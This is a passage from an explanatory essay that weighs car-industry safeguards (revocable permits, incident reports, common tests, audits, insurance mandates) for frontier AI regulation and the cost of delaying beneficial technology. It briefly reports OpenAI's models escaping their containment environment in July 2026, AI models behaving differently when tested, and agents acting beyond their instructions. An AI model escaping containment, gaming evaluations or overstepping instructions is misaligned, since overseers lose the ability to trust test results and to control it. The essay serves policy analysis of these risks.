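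Some critics think established companies that help write rules want strict ones to hold back smaller competitors. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using fear to win rules that suited it at the expense of startups. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that the company had supported California's SB 53, whose main requirements don't apply to companies with annual revenue of $500 million or less.

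That answers the charge for startups but not for medium-sized companies. If complying with a law cost every developer $5 million a year, a developer with $600 million in annual revenue would spend 0.8% of it on compliance, while one with $60 billion would spend less than 0.01%.

Large companies may also gain an advantage after a law has passed. According to Niestadt, Bertin Martens of Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, argued that the EU's process for writing guidelines on interpreting the AI Act favours established companies. The Commission is taking comments on its draft guidelines for the nudification ban until 8 January 2027, and the largest developers can afford the most lawyers to write their comments.

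The safety advocates who criticized Anthropic's bill had the opposite worry, that developers want weak rules to avoid strong ones. A mild federal law that replaced stricter state laws would benefit Anthropic and all its large competitors. Anthropic called the wording on state laws "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it. The change may settle the complaint about state laws, but it doesn't make it easier for the government to stop a dangerous model.

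The best defence of companies like Anthropic is that a rule can benefit the company that wrote it and still be good for the public. A careful developer already pays for its precautions, so it gains when the law makes its rivals pay for the same ones. That gain comes from reducing the competitive pressure to skip precautions, which the public should want too. Ford and Toyota were in much the same position when they helped found the group that wrote standards for safety operators.

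A fairer test of such proposals is whether they would make their author do more than it already does. The legally required waiting period Amodei proposes does well, because it is much longer than the one Anthropic adopted on its own. The leaked bill does worse where it requires the government to prove imminent catastrophe in court before blocking a model, because that would protect Anthropic's models as well as its competitors'.

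## Which safeguards from the car industry would work for frontier AI?

The car industry safeguards that would probably work best for frontier AI are permits that a regulator can revoke for a single company and mandatory incident reports. Both would have to apply during a model's training and testing, because some of the harm might be impossible to undo after release. Insurance could make developers take large accidents more seriously, though no insurer could cover the very worst. But overly cautious safeguards can also lead to deaths by delaying a technology that saves lives.

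### How the two fields differ

A car crash is visible and local, and investigators can usually trace it to one company. When a Cruise car dragged a woman along a San Francisco street, officials knew by the next morning whose car it was, and California suspended Cruise three weeks later. Harm from an AI model may build up slowly, do a little harm to many people, or have several possible causes. If a criminal planned an attack with help from three companies' chatbots, a regulator might never learn which one's help had mattered.

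Car companies can also correct mistakes through recalls. Miller (2026), in *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*, described a Waymo recall of almost 4,000 cars at once. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can change or withdraw it even faster, but one that releases the model's weights for download can't get the copies back. According to *Regulating Robotaxis*, NHTSA finds it easier to investigate and recall vehicles than to write new rules. For downloadable models, regulators would have to rely on rules, because a recall wouldn't remove the copies people already have.

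Arizona can ignore how Chinese companies test robotaxis in China because those cars can't hit anyone in Arizona. Foreign AI is harder to ignore. A national permit might keep a foreign model off the domestic market, but it wouldn't stop a developer abroad from training the model or a criminal abroad from using it.

Finally, each car crash hurts only a few people, so everyone else can learn from it. Uber and Pennsylvania both changed their practices after Elaine Herzberg's death. Some experts fear that advanced AI could cause human extinction, which would leave nobody to learn from the accident.

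### What they have in common

In both fields, much of the safety evidence comes from the companies themselves. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that frontier developers work so secretively that outsiders often can't verify their safety claims. Cruise had similar control over what officials knew about its crash until they obtained the full video.

Companies in both fields also test unfinished products on the public. Tesla let customers try beta software on ordinary roads, and Google launched its chatbot Bard as an experiment although some of its reviewers thought it wasn't ready. Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser at NHTSA, argued in IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* that such tests matter because AI fails in ways that are hard to predict. Cars from several manufacturers have braked hard for no obvious reason, which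 nobody had anticipated. Language models have become far more capable since Cummings wrote in 2023, but they still surprise their developers. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of the environment meant to contain them.

A few rich companies dominate both self-driving cars and frontier AI, and the two groups overlap. Alphabet owns Google and Waymo, and Elon Musk runs both Tesla and xAI. Having so few companies makes regulation easier, because officials can deal with a handful of companies instead of millions of drivers. But *Regulating Robotaxis* warns that the opportunity to regulate may not last. Uber became established in many cities before officials could enforce their rules, and a popular industry is much harder to restrict.

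### Permits that one company can lose

A permit does most to protect careful companies if the regulator can withdraw it for careless conduct before anyone gets hurt. Suppose that in the earlier two-firm race, with a 20% accident risk, an inspector has some chance of catching each firm that cuts corners, and a firm that gets caught drops out. If that chance is above about 22%, neither firm gains by cutting corners first. If it is above about 14%, a careful firm no longer gains by copying a rival that already does. The second threshold is lower because a careful firm wins the whole prize whenever the inspector catches its rival. Under a rule that hurt both firms after any accident, each firm's loss had to be three times the prize to stop a careful firm from copying a careless one.

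Arizona did not use its power this way against Uber, nor did California against Cruise. Each state suspended the company only after one of the company's cars had hit someone. Pennsylvania came closer when it asked applicants how they would deal with inattentive operators, although its permits were voluntary.

AI permits would need several stages, as California's do for self-driving cars. A developer might need one permit to train a very large model, another to use it inside the company and a third to release it. Releasing the weights would call for the strictest review, because suspending the permit afterwards could not undo the release. It also matters whether the developer or the government has the burden of proof. Cruise had to satisfy California before it could return to the road. Under Anthropic's leaked bill, the government would have to convince a court before it could block a model.

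Cummings recommended permits and operating limits for AI, but considered calls for a ban or even a pause irresponsible. She warned that governments employ too few people who understand the technology. That shortage could make permits slow and arbitrary. Zoox got permission to charge fares four years after it first declared its car legal, and a careful AI developer could lose its market in far less time.

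### Incident reports

Incident reports mainly discourage companies from copying a rival that has dropped a precaution, because reading about the near misses that followed might make them reconsider.

NHTSA's crash-reporting order also helps outsiders check companies' claims. Waymo's crash counts come from the reports it has to file, and it voluntarily publishes its mileage, so any researcher can recalculate its crash rates. A reporting rule for AI should require developers to disclose both incidents and total usage, since ten incidents in a million uses of a model is a far higher rate than ten in a billion.

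The hardest part is deciding what to report. A crash involves physical contact, but an AI incident might be a stolen model, an agent that acted beyond its instructions or an alarming test result. The rule should also cover models that the public can't use. Kierans and colleagues warned that developers may use their most advanced systems internally for long periods, during which regulators would be unlikely to notice a problem. California's SB 53 already requires the largest developers to report critical safety incidents, and other governments could use it as a starting point.

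Raw incident counts would be misleading, because a developer that monitors its models closely will find more incidents than one that barely monitors them. Robotaxis look worse than human drivers for the same reason, since police never hear about roughly a third of injury crashes. A regulator would therefore need to punish late or missing reports rather than high totals, or the rule would reward companies for monitoring less.

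Publishing every report immediately could also backfire. In Ding's model, news of a dangerous capability can make a rival speed up. Developers could first report such findings confidentially to the regulator, which could warn the people at risk before publishing the details.

### Common tests

If every company has to pass the same test before release, no rival can gain time by skipping it. This directly reduces competitive pressure, as China's driver-assistance standard may do once it takes effect. A company that wants to spend longer on safety also doesn't have to explain the delay to its investors.

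Car regulators can compare an automated system with a human driver, but AI regulators have no such obvious standard. They could compare a model with existing tools, as Meta's safety framework does, but then each dangerous release would make the next one seem to add less danger. Fixed limits would prevent one careless developer from lowering the standard for the rest.

A model might also pass a test without being safe. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed emissions tests because the company cheated, but an AI model could learn to behave differently during tests without anyone intending it. Regulators would need to vary the tests and repeat them after major updates.

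Voluntary standards such as UL 4600 may matter in court even though they are not binding. Kierans and colleagues pointed out that American courts judge negligence by what is reasonable, not just by what is common. In a 1932 case, a tugboat's owner breached its duty of care because the boat had no working radio receiver, even though most tugboats lacked one. A developer could similarly lose a lawsuit for ignoring a standard it had never adopted, while a careful developer could use its records to show that it had acted reasonably. This should discourage carelessness, but only where a victim survives, identifies the developer and can prove what caused the harm.

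### Outside audits

A developer without reliable information about its rivals may assume they are cutting corners on safety and do the same. An independent audit could correct that assumption. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, restraint is possible partly because each firm can see what the other is doing.

Waymo's school bus violations continued after its software fix, which shows why even a company with a good record needs outside checks. Schools in Atlanta recorded six violations in addition to those in Austin, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). School districts could discover these violations because they happened on public streets. But nobody outside an AI developer can watch what its models do during training, so an auditor needs access to the company's systems.

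The auditor's independence matters too. The companies that signed the White House accord will hire their own auditors, much as Cruise hired the firms that investigated its crash. A regulator could instead choose the auditor, bill the developer for the audit and require publication of the main findings.

Even an independent auditor may examine the wrong thing, because good procedures don't guarantee good decisions. Waymo reported that an outside audit found its remote assistance followed the industry's best practices, yet a remote operator was involved when one of its cars passed a stopped school bus. Before the Fukushima nuclear disaster in 2011, companies and officials in Japan's nuclear industry formally complied with safety procedures while overlooking uncomfortable facts, according to research cited by Kierans and colleagues. Auditors of AI developers should therefore test models themselves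 and speak to staff who disagree with management, as well as read the safety framework.

### Liability and insurance

If a careless developer has to pay for the harm it causes, skimping on safety becomes less profitable. Insurance weakens this incentive to be careful because the insurer pays instead, a problem economists call moral hazard. But the insurer also wants to avoid paying, so it may inspect its customers, demand precautions and charge risky companies more.

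*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines when the second effect is stronger. Trout works for an AI insurance company, although the company did not fund the research. The analysis suggests that compulsory insurance would do little about everyday failures, which already lose developers customers. It could do more about rare catastrophes, because preventing them seldom wins customers. A company racing for market share may ignore a disaster that will probably never happen, but it would have to pay the insurance premium every year.

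Competition turned out to matter more than developers being too poor to pay for a disaster, which Trout had expected to be the main problem. Commercial insurers could cover at most about $20 billion for one company, and a company like Alphabet could pay that itself. Trout compares two ways to make insurance compulsory.

| Feature | Weaker mandate | Stronger mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Who needs insurance | Many developers and companies that use AI | A few frontier developers |
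| What it covers | Many harms, most of them small | Named catastrophes that insurers normally exclude |
| Minimum cover | About $100 million | About $2 billion or more |
| Insurance from a company's own subsidiary | Allowed | Banned |
| Likely effect on safety | Little | Inspections and research by a specialist insurer |

The stronger version would be expensive. Insurers told Trout that they might charge 6% to 10% of the maximum payout for cover of a few hundred million dollars. At those rates, $2 billion of cover would cost $120 million to $200 million a year. Insurers would probably refuse to sell that much, so Trout suggests that governments encourage developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. If developers didn't form one, governments could make existing insurers share the risk.

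Mutual insurance would change a careful company's incentives more than ordinary insurance would. If a careless rival might raise everyone's premiums, the careful company has a reason to inspect the rival rather than copy its lower standards. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American nuclear plant owners realized that a disaster at one plant could ruin them all, and they set up an institute to inspect one another. Their mutual insurer now sells cover only to the institute's members and uses the inspections to set premiums.

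This history also gives some reason for doubt. Three Mile Island had liability insurance, and the accident still happened. Since 1975, the law had also required plant owners to share the cost of a very large accident, but they would have paid only afterwards. They created an effective system of inspections only after an accident had frightened them and they had started paying premiums in advance. Federal regulators could also revoke a plant's licence, so owners always had a reason to comply besides peer pressure.

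A mutual insurer could even keep safety standards low. When courts judge a company's care against industry practice, an insurer that covers the whole industry may prefer not to raise the standard. Trout proposes strict liability, under which a developer pays for harm whether or not it was careless. Competitors might also use a mutual to keep out newcomers, so a regulator would have to supervise its membership rules.

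Ahead of its planned launches in London and Munich, Waymo arranged for Allianz Partners to provide insurance, claims handling and safety research. Car insurers can estimate costs from plenty of crashes, but insurers of frontier AI would have almost no losses to study. Insurers have priced some rare risks well, including nuclear accidents, but they were unprepared for the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the long closures during the COVID-19 pandemic. Trout pointed out that governments did not foresee those events either.

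Governments could limit a developer's liability in return for stricter precautions. American law caps nuclear operators' liability, and Kierans and colleagues suggested a similar bargain for AI developers that obtain a safety certificate. The offer might attract companies that would otherwise oppose regulation, but victims or taxpayers would bear any losses above the cap. Another nuclear rule, which keeps operators liable when poor security lets outsiders cause harm, seems more clearly useful. It would give AI developers a stronger reason to protect their models from theft.

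Insurance can't help with human extinction, because no company could pay for the loss and no one would be alive to make a claim. Insurance also does little about harm spread across millions of people, none of whom can show which developer caused it. Precautions against large accidents might reduce the risk of extinction too, but only if the two have similar causes.

### Promises that depend on rivals

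A company may refuse to promise restraint because it fears being the only one. It could instead make a promise that takes effect once its rivals make the same one. In the two-firm race with a 20% accident risk, a firm that stays careful alone has an expected payoff of 36. With a conditional promise, it can expect 50 if the rival joins and can still get 48 by cutting corners too if the rival refuses, so it risks nothing by making the offer.

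The danger is that a firm will join the agreement and then secretly cut corners, which gives it an expected payoff of 64 and leaves 36 for the firm that kept its word. Such agreements therefore need inspections, and probably penalties. OpenAI's proposal for shared limits on AI's abilities left both unsettled.

The car industry provides little evidence about promises that take effect only once competitors make them too, because its consortium's voluntary standards apply to any company that adopts them, whatever the others do. For AI, a longer waiting period before using new models in research could take effect once all the signatories of the White House accord had agreed to it. That would ease companies' fear of falling behind other American companies, but not Chinese ones. Requiring every developer in the world to join would address both fears, but it would also let any one of them block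 the agreement.

Agreements among competitors could also reduce honest mistakes. Suppose five developers each have a 5% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous model safe. If each decides alone, there is about a 23% chance that at least one will release such a model. Trout argued that a mutual would help because developers could vote for its board, giving them some say over one another's conduct. A competent regulator that issued permits would also provide a second opinion, without asking companies to judge their competitors.

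### When caution costs lives

All these safeguards can slow progress, and delay can kill people. More than 278,000 people died on American roads from 2018 to 2024. In R Street's *What the driverless car debate can teach us about AI*, Kevin Frazier and Adam Thierer blame some of those deaths on the failure of two bills in Congress that would have made it easier to introduce self-driving cars nationwide. They argue that safety campaigners frightened politicians with speculation and treated ordinary driving as an acceptable alternative. They call the people who died because a new technology wasn't available an "invisible graveyard". Nobody can identify which people the technology would have saved, so a regulator faces much less blame for their deaths than for a death caused by a self-driving car, such as Elaine Herzberg's.

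A RAND study supports part of this argument. In *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves compared early and late introduction of self-driving cars in 500 scenarios. In one scenario, cars that are 10% safer than the average driver go on sale in 2020, and further experience makes them about 90% safer by 2035. They save 1.1 million American lives by 2070, compared with 580,000 if regulators insist on nearly perfect cars and sales start in 2040. Waiting did not save more lives in the long run in any of the scenarios.

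Releasing self-driving cars early saves more lives partly because people take decades to replace their old cars, and partly because time on the road provides the experience that makes later versions safer. A company that launches before its rivals feel ready may therefore be right, and may teach those rivals things they could not have learned from further tests. Kalra's spouse was president of Nuro, a self-driving company, at the time, though RAND stated that he and his employers had no influence on the study.

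Waymo's results make the benefits much less speculative than they were in 2017. Waymo compared 271 million driverless miles, up to June 2026, with human driving in the same areas. Its cars had about three crashes that caused serious injury or death, whereas human drivers would have had about 58. They also had 82% fewer crashes causing any injury. Waymo designed the comparison, but others can check the data. A separate study of insurance claims, over 25 million miles, found similarly large reductions.

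The comparison covers only surface streets in five metropolitan areas, not the freeways where Waymo's cars drove into construction zones. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) noted that the cars drive only on urban roads Waymo has already mapped. Waymo also doesn't give a separate result for deaths because its cars haven't driven far enough.

Waymo's record is good evidence against waiting for perfection, but it doesn't support carelessness. Waymo removed the driver earlier than its American rivals, but only after eight years of development, so a company can be both bold and careful. Uber's cars in 2018 were far below the standard in the RAND scenario. They needed human help about every 13 miles, so putting a second person in each car would have slowed Uber somewhat without denying the public a safer way to travel.

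Frazier and Thierer probably also exaggerate what the two bills could have achieved. Waymo held a permit for driverless testing in California for more than a year without using it, so the law was not holding it back there. Scale was another obstacle. If cars that prevented 90% of deaths had driven 1% of America's miles, they would have saved roughly 360 of the about 40,000 lives lost each year. That 1% is 32 billion miles a year, more than 100 times the total in Waymo's analysis. The bills might have helped companies reach that mileage sooner, but no law could have produced a large enough fleet in 2018.

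Recklessness may even cause the delay that Frazier and Thierer fear. Kalra warned that a backlash against one crash could halt the industry, potentially causing the greatest loss of life of all. She thought the cars should probably be introduced when their driving was somewhere between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. If one company's crash led to a nationwide ban, people would also die in crashes that its safer rivals' cars would have prevented.

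### When mistakes can't be undone

The RAND argument works because society can recover from early mistakes. A few people die in crashes that a later car would have avoided, engineers improve the software, and the lives saved over the following decades outweigh the early losses. Many uses of AI are similar. If an AI system that helps doctors makes fewer errors than they do, patients could die while hospitals wait for a perfect one. Hospitals can also stop using the system if it performs badly.

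This argument fails if a catastrophe is irreversible, because there would be no later decades in which to make up the loss. Frazier and Thierer write that "Real-world results, not speculative fears, must dictate governance." Waymo has such results because its cars drove millions of miles and sometimes crashed, but nobody could measure the risk of human extinction that way.

Even so, the possibility of catastrophe doesn't justify every delay. Suppose advanced AI would prevent 10% of the roughly 60 million deaths in the world each year. Delaying it by a year would then result in 6 million more deaths, the same number expected from a 0.075% chance of extinction among the 8 billion people alive today. If the delay lowered the risk of extinction by more than 0.075 percentage points, it would save lives on average. If it didn't lower the risk at all, perhaps because developers in other countries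 carried on, it would cause those deaths without preventing any. Counting future generations would make even smaller reductions in risk worthwhile, but a delay would still have to produce some reduction.

The case against caution is therefore strongest where people can notice and correct a mistake. Frazier and Thierer object to many of the more than 1,500 AI proposals that were pending across the United States when they wrote. Some of the proposals cover uses where mistakes can be corrected, such as setting prices. But Frazier and Thierer would also stop the states from regulating the training and release of the most capable models, where the case against caution is weakest. They want a national framework instead. If Congress took away the states' powers before agreeing on strong federal rules, the least reversible risks could end up with the weakest safeguards.
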